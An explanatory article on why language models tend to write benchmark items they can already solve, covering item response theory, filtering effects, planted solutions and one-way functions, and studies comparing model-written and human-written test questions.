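# Why language models write test items within their own competence

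## Test items, answer keys and the writer's own ability

Researchers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with recorded answers, to measure what a language model can do and to compare models. Developers now use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write test questions as well as to answer them. The questions tend to be ones that current models can already answer, often including the model that wrote them. When asked for something harder, models often produce questions that are tedious, unclear or marked with the wrong answer. It is still unclear how general this pattern is and what causes it.

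In psychometrics, the study of mental tests, an item is one test question together with its answer key, the answer recorded as correct. A person or a program marks each response against the key. A multiple-choice item has one correct option and several wrong ones, called distractors. A mathematics item usually asks for a single number or formula, so that software can check whether a response is equivalent to the key. A programming puzzle is a short program that returns true for some inputs and false for the rest. The solver has to find an input that returns true, and running the program on that input checks the answer.

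The writer of an item is the model that produces it, and a solver is a model that attempts it without seeing the key or the writer's notes. For example, the question "How many prime numbers lie between 10 and 30?" with the key 6 is a valid item because the wording is clear, there is one definite answer, and the key is correct (11, 13, 17, 19, 23 and 29). If the key were 5, the item would be miskeyed, and every solver that counted correctly would be marked wrong. If the question asked how many "interesting" primes lie in the range, no key could be correct. Scores alone don't distinguish a broken item from a hard one, because solvers fail both.

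### Why developers have models write items

The plainest reason to have language models write test items is money. In *The Token Games*, Henniger and Poesia (2026) had 18 models write programming puzzles for one another, and the whole tournament cost about $2,400. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written questions, used a $500,000 prize pool to attract submissions. That is about two hundred times as much, though a prize pool and a computing bill are not quite the same kind of expense.

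Older tests also stop distinguishing the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to separate statistically and lie near the highest score any model has reached. By its index, 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. Several leading models now score above 90 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists recent frontier models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, whose developers report no MMLU score, though developers can have other motives for leaving a score out. Replacements take time to build, and *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) notes that a human-written test may not be feasible for languages with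 little labelled data. *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds that the best models have begun to surpass the abilities of the people who would write their tests.

Once a test is public, its questions or close variants can turn up in training data, so a high score may reflect recall. New items reduce this risk of contamination but don't remove it. In one of Henniger and Poesia's duels, GPT-5.5 wrote a puzzle about the first block of the Bitcoin ledger that seemed to require searching four billion possibilities, and Claude Opus 4.7 solved it by recalling the answer, a famous number.

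It is too early to tell whether model-written tests will last longer than the ones they replace. Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks curated by experts held up better than others of comparable age. Fully synthetic benchmarks had shown little saturation, but they were also new.

### Why solvable items cannot rank strong models

If every model answers an item correctly, they all get the same score on it, and the same is true of a whole test. In *MathDuels*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write mathematics problems under prompts that described a competition and asked for difficult problems. Of the 559 problems that passed a validity check, about 39% were solved by every model other than the author and so contributed nothing to the ranking.

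The effect grows with the strength of the models. *SimGuide* (2026) compares several methods on a test of planning around a user's preferences. On the same items, the test separated the methods in all five comparisons when Llama 3.3 70B did the planning, in three with GPT-4o, and in two with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a test weighted towards easy items can also make two models look tied when they differ a good deal on hard ones, because a benchmark score is an average over items.

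Solvable items still have some value beyond the score. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), judge models compared the solvers' work in pairs of transcripts, all from correctly solved items. These comparisons predicted ability on harder items with less than a fifth of the error of predictions from the saturated scores alone. The method was less reliable when a new kind of model appeared, as judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. Ranking models by score, which is how nearly everyone uses a benchmark, still requires harder items.

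### Difficulty depends on who is solving

The simplest measure of difficulty is the solve rate, the share of a solver's attempts that match a correct key. It is similar to item facility in educational testing, the proportion of test-takers who answer an item correctly. Both numbers are hard to interpret without knowing who took the test. For example, Henniger and Poesia gave the valid puzzles written by Gemini 3.1 Pro to three outside models. Qwen3.8 27B solved 72% of them, GPT-5.4 Nano 67% and Grok 4 Fast 22%.

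Item response theory deals with this by putting solvers and items on one scale. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each solver an ability and each item a difficulty:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When a solver's ability equals a question's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The chance approaches 100% as ability rises further above difficulty, and zero as it falls further below. Researchers collect a table of right and wrong answers from many solvers and find the abilities and difficulties that best fit it. Tomikawa and Uto (2025), in *Difficulty-Controllable Multiple-Choice Question Generation Using Large Language Models and Direct Preference Optimization*, used question-answering programs of varied strength as solvers because pupils' answers would have been too expensive to collect. This method measures difficulty rather than relying on what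 someone requested or guessed. It assumes the answer keys are correct, since a wrong key raises the estimated difficulty just as a hard question does.

A worked example shows why easy items fail to rank solvers. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fitted a more elaborate model of this family to 11 benchmarks and found that the hardest items rarely exceeded a difficulty of 1.0, while the top solvers had abilities well above 3.0. To use values of that size in the plain Rasch formula, suppose two strong solvers have abilities of 3.0 and 3.5.

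| Item difficulty | Solver at 3.0 | Solver at 3.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 98.2% | 98.9% | 0.7 points |
| 1.0 | 88.1% | 92.4% | 4.3 points |
| 3.25 | 43.8% | 56.2% | 12.4 points |

On 200 items of difficulty −1.0, the better solver's expected lead is between one and two correct answers, which is less than the chance variation in a single run. The expected lead rises to about 25 on 200 items of difficulty 3.25.

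The formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so the zero point of these estimates is arbitrary, and researchers fix it by choosing a reference model. If every solver gets an item right, the answers show that its difficulty is low but set no lower limit on the estimate. MathDuels applies a small penalty to extreme values to keep the estimates for such items finite.

*Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) treats Rasch-type difficulties as effectively independent of the sample of solvers when the statistical model fits well, whereas *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) stresses that they depend on the population of solvers. The two positions are compatible. With a good fit, difficulties stay about the same when some solvers are replaced by others of the same general kind, but a new generation of language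 models with different strengths can reorder the items.

### Easy for whom

The claim that models write easy test items can mean that the items are easy for the model that wrote them, easy for other models, or easier than items people write. Discussions often conflate these meanings, though each has to be measured separately.

The solve rate of a panel that excludes the writer measures how well other models can solve an item. MathDuels provides only this measurement, because its protocol never has a model attempt its own problems. The 39% figure therefore doesn't show whether the writers could have solved those problems or any of the others.

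Comparing model-written test items with human-written ones requires the same solvers to take both sets, on the same subject and in the same format, with answer keys checked to the same standard. Yuan and colleagues measured something different, "self-bias". They divided a model's score on a test it had written by the average score of a group of reference models on that test, then subtracted the same ratio for a human-written test. Across seven models, self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding, so the models did relatively better on their own tests. But the division cancels out how hard each test was overall, so a model could get most of its own items wrong and still have a large self-bias, provided the reference models did worse.

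Testing whether an item is easy for its writer requires a cold re-solve, in which the writer attempts the item in a fresh session, without its notes, and so has only what any other solver has. The item is within the writer's competence if the writer usually answers it correctly under those conditions. A correct answer key doesn't show this, because a writer can start from the answer and build the question around it. For example, a writer can easily multiply two large primes and ask for the factors of the product, which makes a valid item whose key the writer never had to work out. Other models' results don't show it either, because they can differ widely from the writer's own. In *The Token Games*, GPT-5.4 re-solved 82.8% of its valid puzzles cold, while its opponents solved about 36% of them. For Claude Haiku 4.5, both figures were about 98%.

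A cold re-solve also needs an answer key checked by someone or something other than the writer. A model that makes a mistake while writing the key may repeat it while answering, and its wrong answer is then marked correct. Yuan and colleagues estimated that wrong keys of this sort account for about two thirds of self-bias in mathematics and four fifths in language understanding. They used OpenAI's o3-mini in place of human annotators, so these estimates depend on the accuracy of its answers. Programming puzzles avoid the problem, since a wrong solution fails when the program runs.

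### Three claims, and what would count against them

The pattern described at the outset contains three claims, and the evidence for one need not carry over to the others.

Language models may write items that cluster at difficulties they can handle. To test this, the model has to solve a whole batch of its own valid items in a fresh context, without the answer key. The test also needs batches from prompts that asked for hard items, because easy items written without that instruction are weak evidence of the model's limits.

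*Asking a model for harder items mostly produces defective ones.* Solve rates will fall whether the new items are harder or defective, so a drop alone can't confirm this claim. Someone has to sort the failed items into valid, unclear and miskeyed ones. If most of the added failures are on valid items, the claim is wrong.

A model might write easy items because of its limited solving ability, but it might also be imitating the textbook exercises in its training data or discarding any question whose answer key it cannot confirm. To show that solving ability is the cause, researchers would have to vary it and hold everything else constant, for instance by changing how well one model solves problems without changing its instructions for writing them. A correlation across different models is weaker evidence, because a model that solves problems better usually follows instructions better too.

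Language models sometimes write valid items with correct keys that they then fail to solve in a fresh attempt. The models in Henniger and Poesia's study re-solved 90.0% of their valid puzzles but failed to re-solve more than 900 others, each of which had a solution that had already passed the program's check. So a model can write an item beyond its own ability, and the clustering claim holds only as a claim about proportions. How much each counterexample matters depends on why the model failed. A single miss may be an arithmetic slip on an item the model would get right nine times in ten, and only repeated fresh attempts can distinguish that from an item beyond its ability.

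## Why a model's solving ability might limit what it writes, and why it need not

Solving ability does not strictly limit what a model can write, but it could still be the usual reason that a model's test items stay within its competence. At least three other explanations are possible, and each predicts a different result if the conditions of writing change.

### Four explanations

The most direct explanation is that a model that invents a question normally has to work out the answer too, so its answer keys are reliable only for questions it can solve. It can write harder questions, but their keys will often be wrong. This "key limit" predicts that a model with correct keys from elsewhere, such as a program that builds question and answer together, will write many more valid items that it fails when it tries to solve them without the key. If its items stay just as easy, the key limit is not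 the main cause.

The limit depends on what the model can solve while writing, which may be more than it can solve later. A model writing an item can try the problem ten times or adjust the question until it finds an answer, but when it later solves the finished item from scratch, it gets only one attempt. So even if the need for a correct answer key strongly limits what a model can write, it can still write a few valid items that it usually couldn't solve.

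Another possibility is that models write plenty of hard items, but these are filtered out before the test is finished. Many developers have a model solve each candidate item again and discard it if the answers disagree. If this selection is the explanation, the discards should include valid hard items, and turning off the filter should raise the share of hard items among the valid ones. An expert could refute the explanation by reviewing the discards and finding almost nothing but broken questions.

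A third possibility is that models imitate the questions they were trained on. Language models learn by continuing existing text, and most test questions in that text are presumably standard exercises. A model asked for a new item may reproduce a familiar type with new numbers or combine two familiar types. The difficulty of its items should then follow the difficulty of the examples in its training text or prompt, regardless of its own solving ability. A model that became much better at solving without being trained on new questions would keep writing items of the same difficulty. If its items became harder as it improved, that would be evidence against imitation.

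Finally, the writer may be unable to tell what makes an item hard. It may add steps or use bigger numbers when solvers mainly struggle to spot which method applies. This difficulty blindness predicts a weak relation between requested and measured difficulty, which studies of models' difficulty judgements test directly, and a clear improvement once the writer sees how solvers did. But blindness alone would produce items that are too hard about as often as items that are too easy. To explain why most items are easy, the writer must also have some default level of difficulty, which could come from imitation.

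These causes can operate together, and results that fit one often fit another. In *CoDiQ*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a "generator capacity ceiling": a model struggles to write questions much harder than those it can reliably reason about. They gave models 200 fairly simple mathematics and programming questions and asked for harder versions, for up to eight rounds. The process stopped when Qwen3-32B, acting as a checker, judged a new question unsolvable, or when the estimated difficulty fell. With a plain prompt, the hardest accepted questions averaged 26 on a relative difficulty scale of 0 to 100 for the smallest Qwen3 model, 39 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 53 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

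That looks like a ceiling set by ability. But the checker tested whether a question was solvable, not whether its recorded answer was correct, so wrong keys can't fully explain the pattern. Selection may be part of it, since questions that Qwen3-32B could not make sense of were rejected. Peng and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write harder questions. Its score reached 58.5, up from 45.8 for the untrained model under their more elaborate prompt, and above the 54.8 of the 32-billion version. This suggests that practice at writing can raise the ceiling of a fairly small model, but the evidence is limited because other models estimated the difficulty, the training rewarded much the same estimates, and the training may also have improved the model's solving.

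### How a filter removes the hard items

A small calculation shows how strong selection can be. Suppose a model writes 100 candidate items. Seventy are easy, and it answers each correctly 95% of the time, while the other thirty are hard, and it answers each correctly 30% of the time. The model writes the answer key by solving each item once. The developer then has it solve each item twice more and keeps only the items for which all three answers are correct.

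If the attempts are independent, 70 × 0.95³ ≈ 60 easy items survive and 30 × 0.3³ ≈ 0.8 hard ones.

| Requirement | Easy items left | Hard items left | Hard share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 30% |
| Correct key | 66.5 | 9 | 11.9% |
| Correct key and one correct re-solve | 63.2 | 2.7 | 4.1% |
| Correct key and two correct re-solves | 60.0 | 0.8 | 1.3% |

The second row shows the effect of the answer-key limit alone, which cuts the share of hard items from 30% to about 12%. The two re-solves then cut it to about 1.3%, discarding about eight of the nine hard items whose keys were right. Someone who saw only the finished test would conclude that the model hardly ever writes a hard question, even though 30% of its candidates were hard.

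The calculation ignores cases where wrong answers agree. A real filter has no access to the correct answers, so it can detect only whether three answers match. Suppose half of all attempts at each hard item end in the same tempting mistake. Then 30 × 0.5³ = 3.75 miskeyed items get through, compared with 0.8 valid hard ones, so most of the items that look difficult have wrong keys.

The result also depends on the assumption of independence. At the other extreme, the model always solves the same nine hard items and always fails the other 21. Requiring a correct key has then already removed those 21, so re-solving removes nothing more, and the hard share stays near 12%. The remaining nine are hard only for others, because the model solves them every time.

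Researchers who test search algorithms faced this problem before language models existed. They needed puzzles that were certain to have a solution, so they generated puzzles at random and kept only those solved by a complete solver, a program guaranteed to find a solution or prove that none exists. *Generating Satisfiable Problem Instances* points out that this method cannot produce puzzles too hard for the solver. It proposes a generator that creates only solvable puzzles instead.

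If the answer keys are correct from the start, a developer can reverse the filter and keep the items that solvers fail. In the example above, if all 100 keys were right, keeping only the items that the model got wrong on one fresh attempt would leave, on average, 3.5 easy items and 21 hard ones, so 86% of the remaining items would be hard. This method depends on getting correct keys without solving the items.

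### Setting problems one cannot solve

A writer can create a problem that is harder to solve than to check by starting with the answer. For example, the writer can multiply the primes 6,857 and 7,919 to get 54,300,583, then ask for the factors. Someone given only the product must search for them, while the writer can check any response with one multiplication.

The gap between multiplying primes and factoring their product becomes enormous as the primes get larger. A computer multiplies two 135-digit numbers in far less than a second. In September 2026 Stephen Weis factored RSA-896, a published challenge number of 270 digits, after using Claude to adapt existing factoring software. Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years of computing.

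Multiplying primes is the standard candidate for a one-way function. A function *f* is one-way if a computer can calculate *f(x)* quickly from *x*, but no efficient program, given *f(x)* for a randomly chosen *x*, has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. To make a test item from any such function, the writer picks *x* at random, calculates *y = f(x)*, and asks for any input that *f* turns into *y*. A program marks a response by applying *f* to it and comparing the result with *y*, so neither writing nor marking the item requires running the function backwards.

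A more general version of the trick is to choose a solution first and build a problem around it, which is called planting a solution. In *On Generating Solved Instances of Computational Problems*, a paper from a 1988 conference, Abadi, Allender and colleagues (1990) worked out when this produces hard problems. They consider a program that outputs a problem and a solution, and an adversary that sees only the problem. The program is "invulnerable" if every efficient adversary fails to find any solution at least some fixed share of the time, for infinitely many problem sizes.

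Invulnerable generators and one-way functions are nearly equivalent. Given a one-way function, the random-input recipe above is an invulnerable generator. Conversely, every invulnerable generator defines a function that turns its random choices into the published problem. An adversary who could invert this function could recover choices that lead to the problem, repeat the generator's steps with them and read off the solution. So if the problems are hard to solve, the function must be hard to invert.

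Abadi and colleagues also proved that the reversed filter, which discards the problems an adversary solves and keeps the rest, can make a generator's problems harder. If every efficient adversary fails at least a share *a* of the time, but some adversary still does well, using that adversary as the filter raises the guaranteed share to at least 2*a*/(1 + *a*). Starting from one half, repeated rounds give 67%, 80%, 89% and 94%, and the share can get arbitrarily close to 100%. The method is safe only because each problem comes with a solution known to be correct before anyone tries to solve it.

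### Planted solutions can leak

A correct answer key doesn't guarantee a hard problem. Abadi and colleagues give the example of 3SAT, a puzzle made of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The solver has to decide which variables are true so that every condition holds. Finding a solution is hard in general, but writing a puzzle around a chosen solution looks simple. The writer secretly decides which variables are true, then adds conditions one by one, picking three variables at random for each. A condition can label its three variables true or false in eight ways, and the writer randomly chooses one of the seven that the secret solution satisfies.

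Suppose A is true in the secret solution. Of the seven permitted conditions, four contain "A is true" and only three contain "A is false", because the missing eighth condition contained "A is false". Given enough conditions, a solver can count which label appears more often for each variable and read off the whole solution without searching. The number of conditions needed grows roughly as *n* ln *n* for *n* variables. The writer can balance the counts by also requiring each condition to contain a label that is false in the secret solution. The solver can then recover the solution from statistics on pairs of variables, but this takes more conditions, on the order of *n*² ln *n*.

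In another of their examples, the writer picks a secret subset of a list of numbers and publishes the list and the subset's total. Lagarias and Odlyzko had found a sophisticated algorithm that recovers the subset when the numbers are large enough. In both examples, the planted key was right but the item was much easier than it looked. The only fault was difficulty blindness, which can affect expert writers.

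Planting a solution probably won't work for every kind of problem either. Karg, Köbler and Schuler (1999), in *The Complexity of Generating Test Instances*, cite a proof by Watanabe that some search problems with easily checked solutions have no generator of certified test instances unless two classes of very long computations, RE and NE, are equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

### A teacher, a gifted pupil and five possible worlds

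Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, turned the question into a story. As a boy, the mathematician Gauss is said to have embarrassed his teacher by adding the numbers from 1 to 100 almost at once. In Impagliazzo's sequel, the teacher, Professor Grouse, wants revenge by setting a problem that Gauss cannot solve, but he also has to show his students the answer afterwards. That restricts him to problems whose solutions are easy to check, a class called NP. Problems that a computer can solve efficiently form the class P. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same, and Impagliazzo described five worlds we might live in, depending on the answer and some related facts.

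| World | What is true there | How Grouse fares |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something close to it | Gauss turns the method of checking an answer into a method of finding one, and Grouse always loses |
| Heuristica | Hard problems exist, but finding one takes a lot of work | Grouse might need a week to find a problem that keeps Gauss busy for a day |
| Pessiland | Hard problems are easy to produce, but one-way functions don't exist | Grouse can defeat Gauss but can't answer the problem either |
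| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but strangers cannot agree on a secret in public | Grouse picks *x*, asks for an input that gives *f(x)*, and wins |
| Cryptomania | Strangers can agree on a secret in public | Grouse and a favourite pupil can agree aloud, in class, on a problem that both can answer and Gauss can't |

A language model under the key limit is in a position closest to Pessiland, because it can write hard questions but has no way to produce them together with their answers. In Minicrypt, a teacher can do this with a procedure that easily turns an answer into a question but is hard to reverse, and the teacher can be a much weaker mathematician than the pupil.

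Heuristica also has a counterpart, in which writing an item well placed for a strong solver takes about as much work as solving it. A writer can still succeed there by using more computing time than the solver has, but the time needed rises with every improvement in the solvers.

### What is assumed, and what 2026 changed

No one has proved that one-way functions exist. Their existence would imply that P and NP differ, which is also unproved, but P ≠ NP doesn't obviously imply that they exist. Abadi and colleagues constructed an artificial setting in which every program can consult the same extra source of answers. In that setting, P and NP differ but no invulnerable generator exists. A proof that P ≠ NP makes it possible to generate hard problems along with their solutions would therefore have to use methods that fail in that setting, and many standard methods still work there. The assumption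 that factoring is hard has even less theoretical support. Impagliazzo wrote that confidence in it rests on the failure of two decades of research to find a good method, and noted that a quantum computer could factor efficiently.

AI systems have since produced several results close to these assumptions. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that VP and VNP differ. This question is the algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, and the proofs show that some polynomials have no efficient arithmetic circuit. An Oxford researcher quoted in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) said that P versus NP itself still needs new mathematical methods. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, also describe P versus NP as open, and add that AI had not publicly broken any widely used modern encryption.

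Other results made particular problems easier. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports cheaper attacks on 1,024-bit RSA keys, an old size, while keys of 2,048 bits and more remain secure. In July Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate digital signature scheme that nobody had yet deployed. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, describes an AI-discovered quantum algorithm for RingLWE and ModuleLWE, two problems that underlie some of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The algorithm is too slow to use in practice, even on a large quantum computer, but the two problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers in theory.

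These losses matter less for test writing than for security. Public-key encryption needs a function with a hidden shortcut for the owner of the key, and there are few candidates. A test writer can use any one-way function. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), raised the possibility that we live in Impagliazzo's Minicrypt, where public-key encryption is impossible. One-way functions still exist there, so Professor Grouse can still set problems with known answers that Gauss can't solve. A test item also needs to defeat only particular solvers with limited computing time, which is a much weaker requirement than keeping a secret for decades.

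### Why the trick rarely fits an exam question

Planting works when a mechanical procedure leads from the answer to the question, the question doesn't reveal the answer, and someone can check a response without knowing how to find it. Programming puzzles meet these conditions, and models have defeated their opponents with puzzles that use cryptographic functions. Some mathematics meets them too. A writer can choose *x*² e^(sin *x*), apply the fixed rules of differentiation to get (2*x* + *x*² cos *x*) e^(sin *x*), and ask for an integral of the result. Finding an integral often takes some insight.

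The writer can also choose the answer first for a question about which drug suits a patient with three conditions, or why a treaty collapsed. But no calculation leads from the name of a drug to a patient for whom it is the single best choice. The writer has to know the medicine, including why each of the other drugs is worse. An error there makes the answer key wrong, and no program will detect it.

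Multiple choice undermines this method even where it would otherwise work. If a question offers four pairs of factors for a large number, the solver can multiply each pair and pick the one that fits, which is the same easy check that lets the writer be sure of the key. Questions with a single recorded answer have a different weakness, because the planted solution may not be the only one. A marker that compares responses with the key will reject any other correct answer, so the item needs either a proof that the solution is unique or a program that accepts any valid response.

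Examiners also usually want a question that is hard because of the reasoning it requires. One-way functions are hard because no known reasoning helps, so a model that fails to factor a 270-digit number has shown only that it lacks a few decades of GPU time.

A looser version of the trick does work for ordinary factual questions. In *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) give the writer a source document that the solver doesn't see. Turning a paragraph into a question is easier than answering that question from memory, and they compare this to NP problems, where checking a solution is easier than finding one. They consider it difficult to write useful tests from a model's memory alone. The comparison to NP is only an analogy, because the solver lacks a fact rather than facing a long computation. A solver that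 read the same document during training can answer easily.

### Can a model write what it does not understand?

So far the writer has avoided solving by using a special procedure, but language models might not need one, because producing something and understanding it may be separate abilities for them. West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that generative models learn to produce expert-like output without acquiring the understanding a person would need to produce it. Specifically, they hypothesized that if a person and a model are equally good at generating output for a task, the person should be clearly better at understanding it.

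They tested this in two ways. In one set of experiments, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did the same tasks in two forms, writing a response and picking the correct one from a list. Crowd workers also did the picking tasks and judged whether written responses were correct. The human-written responses they judged were the datasets' own reference responses, which other people had written earlier. The 13 language datasets covered dialogue, summarising, reading and common sense. On ten of them, at least one model beat people at writing but lost to them at picking, and on seven both models did. The gap widened when the wrong options were subtle. GPT-4 chose the right summary of a news article every time when the alternatives were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were carefully made, while people's accuracy stayed high.

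The other experiments had a model write a passage and then answer multiple-choice questions about it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often answered incorrectly about their own text, and people did better on questions about the same text. West and colleagues assumed that people would answer almost perfectly about passages they had written themselves, which is plausible, but the study did not test it.

West and colleagues suggest that this happens because training rewards a model for reproducing text and rewards understanding only where it helps with that, and because a model has seen far more existing solutions than any person could read. This is close to the imitation explanation. It also implies that a model might write questions well beyond its own ability, since it could copy the style of olympiad problems as readily as that of school exercises without understanding them. But it could not copy the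 answer key to a new question, and the key must be correct, whereas many variations in style are acceptable. If West and colleagues are right, the typical failure should be an expert-looking question with an unreliable answer.

The claim is also compatible with the ordinary expectation that checking is easier than finding, because the two concern different tasks. Checking a completed Sudoku takes seconds and follows a fixed procedure, while solving one takes much longer. There is no fixed procedure for choosing between a good summary and a subtly wrong one, and a model writing its own summary can produce any one of many good ones. Whether generating or verifying is harder therefore depends on how many outputs would be acceptable and how mechanical the check is. Any computer can check a solution to a programming puzzle, but judging a response to an essay question may take as much knowledge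 as writing one.

There was evidence against a sharp separation even in 2023. West and colleagues cite work by Madaan and colleagues in which models improved their own responses by criticising them, and other studies in which models recognised invented content in their own writing. West and colleagues also tested only two language models, both now several generations old. In more recent work on test items, Henniger and Poesia's models re-solved most of their own valid puzzles, which suggests that models can usually solve the items they write when a program guarantees that the answer key is correct. However, those puzzles had already passed a check, and the paradox is mainly about unchecked output. The paradox remains a reasonable account of how GPT-4 behaved, but whether it applies to current models is an open question.

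### Does asking take more skill than answering?

Pratt, Park and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *ASK-E*, that asking is more demanding than answering. They argue that writing a question which separates solvers of different ability takes all the skills needed to answer it, and more. They accept that a writer can pose a question too hard for a solver without understanding it at all, for example by asking for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that an arbitrarily easy question takes no skill either. But they argue that to place a question above one solver's ability and below another's, the writer has to judge how hard it is, which requires understanding how to solve it.

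In their test of the idea, the writer gets two solvers, asks each of them four trial mathematics questions and sees summaries of the responses. It then writes a final question, and succeeds if exactly one solver gets it right. Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a separate session, answers the question three times to establish the correct answer. The 20 solvers form 190 pairs, and each writer met every pair ten times. As a writer, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 44.9% of sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-27B in about 37%, Qwen3.5-4B in 27.2% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in 25.2%. Writers with lower success rates wrote a larger share of questions that were too easy.

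These results count against the key limit as a complete explanation. Another session of Gemini supplied the correct key, yet weaker writers still erred mostly on the easy side. The prompt did ask writers to draft solutions along with their questions, so they may have kept to problems they could solve anyway. Difficulty blindness fits the results better, because only the strongest writers adjusted much to the intended solvers. An independent model failed their questions much more often when they wrote for a harder pair of solvers than for an easier pair. The less capable writers produced questions of about the same difficulty whichever pair they were writing for.

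The scoring is rather forgiving, however, because each solver makes only one attempt and it doesn't matter which of the two is right. If two equally good solvers each have a 50% chance on a question, exactly one will be right half the time, and the question will then count as well placed even though it doesn't separate them. A success rate of 44.9% is therefore partly luck, and isn't the share of questions that distinguish a stronger solver from a weaker one.

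The argument fails as a general rule, and factoring is again the counterexample. The difficulty of a factoring question depends mainly on the number of digits. A writer that cannot factor anything can try 20 digits, then 40, then 60, and stop where one solver succeeds and the other doesn't. It needs to see the solvers' results, but it doesn't need to understand how either solver works. Most subjects have no comparable quantity that a writer can adjust to control difficulty. In competition mathematics, a small change of wording can make a problem trivial or impossible, so judging its difficulty plausibly takes most of the skill needed to solve it.

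Pratt and colleagues' training experiment gives some support to this narrower claim. They trained Qwen3.5-4B only on asking questions, with solvers no stronger than itself and no reward for its own correct answers. They then tested it on four sets of competition problems. Its average accuracy rose on three and fell slightly on the fourth. The largest gain, from 54.2% to 57.2%, was on a set of 30 problems, or about one more problem solved.

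## Model-written items compared with human-written ones

If people and models write items to the same rules, and the same solvers attempt both sets, any difference in scores should come from the writing. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, made this comparison with two reading tests. CondaQA tests whether a reader understands what a negated statement implies, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities, such as counting or subtracting figures in a passage. Crowd workers, who are paid for small online tasks, wrote the original questions about Wikipedia passages. Gill and colleagues had the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo write new questions about passages from the same tests.

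Both tests include bundles of closely related items. A CondaQA bundle pairs one question with four versions of a passage. In one example, the original passage says that a man lost nearly all his possessions except a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could still play the guitar. A "scope edit" changes what the exception covers so that he loses the guitar too, which changes the answer from yes to no. Another edit removes the negating word but keeps the meaning, and a third removes the negation itself. A DROP bundle pairs a question with a version that needs an extra step of reasoning. A solver is "consistent" on a bundle if it gets every item right, which is hard to do with a shortcut.

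### Getting GPT-4 Turbo to follow the rules

Gill and colleagues began with the instructions given to the crowd workers. One of the three researchers judged 16 trial items for each promising prompt, counting an item as valid if it followed the test's rules. At most a quarter of the CondaQA questions and 62.5% of the DROP questions passed. The researchers later checked separately whether the questions were clear and the keys correct.

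A prompt written from scratch raised the validity of CondaQA questions to 37.5% but lowered that of DROP questions to 25%. The largest gains for CondaQA came from having the model write eight questions per passage and keeping the first that passed a series of automatic checks, which raised validity to 81.2%. Adding examples of different types of reasoning to the prompt helped raise DROP's validity from 43.8% to 75%, but it lowered CondaQA's to 37.5%, so Gill and colleagues left the examples out for CondaQA. A final check that each DROP question needed no outside knowledge raised DROP's validity to 100%. In larger samples, final validity was lower, at 72.8% for CondaQA and 88.7% for DROP.

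The edits varied more in validity. GPT-4 Turbo removed a negation correctly 98.2% of the time, but only 65% of its attempts to add a reasoning step to a DROP question were valid. Adding a reasoning step had the lowest success rate of any kind of edit and was the edit most plainly meant to make a question harder.

Gill and colleagues then asked 16 language-technology researchers to imagine building such a test and to choose between human and generated versions without knowing which was which. For CondaQA questions, 35.5% of choices favoured the generated version and 32.3% the human one, and the rest were ties. The researchers also slightly preferred the generated version for DROP questions and for all three CondaQA edits, but they preferred the human version for the added reasoning steps, by 34.4% to 18.8%. The generated versions do much better if only those judged valid by both the researcher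 and one of the authors are counted, but that removes the bad generated items and leaves the bad human ones in. Gill and colleagues think the generated edits did well because they were simpler and followed the rules closely, whereas crowd workers interpreted the rules more loosely and added some flair.

### Scores on the two versions

Gill and colleagues hired 59 people to answer the generated items so that the answer keys wouldn't depend on GPT-4 Turbo. They collected three answers to each item and kept the items on which at least two people agreed. Five models, including GPT-4 Turbo, then took both the human and generated versions. Each table cell gives the score on the human version followed by the score on the generated one. The DROP score gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the key.

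| Solver | CondaQA questions | CondaQA bundles | DROP questions | DROP bundles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 / 79.7 | 39.5 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 81.8 | 28 / 56 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 / 84.1 | 37.2 / 47.7 | 61.7 / 84.8 | 34 / 60 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 / 83.1 | 41.9 / 52.3 | 74.3 / 90.9 | 60 / 76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 / 81.4 | 51.2 / 36.4 | 50.5 / 74.6 | 28 / 30 |
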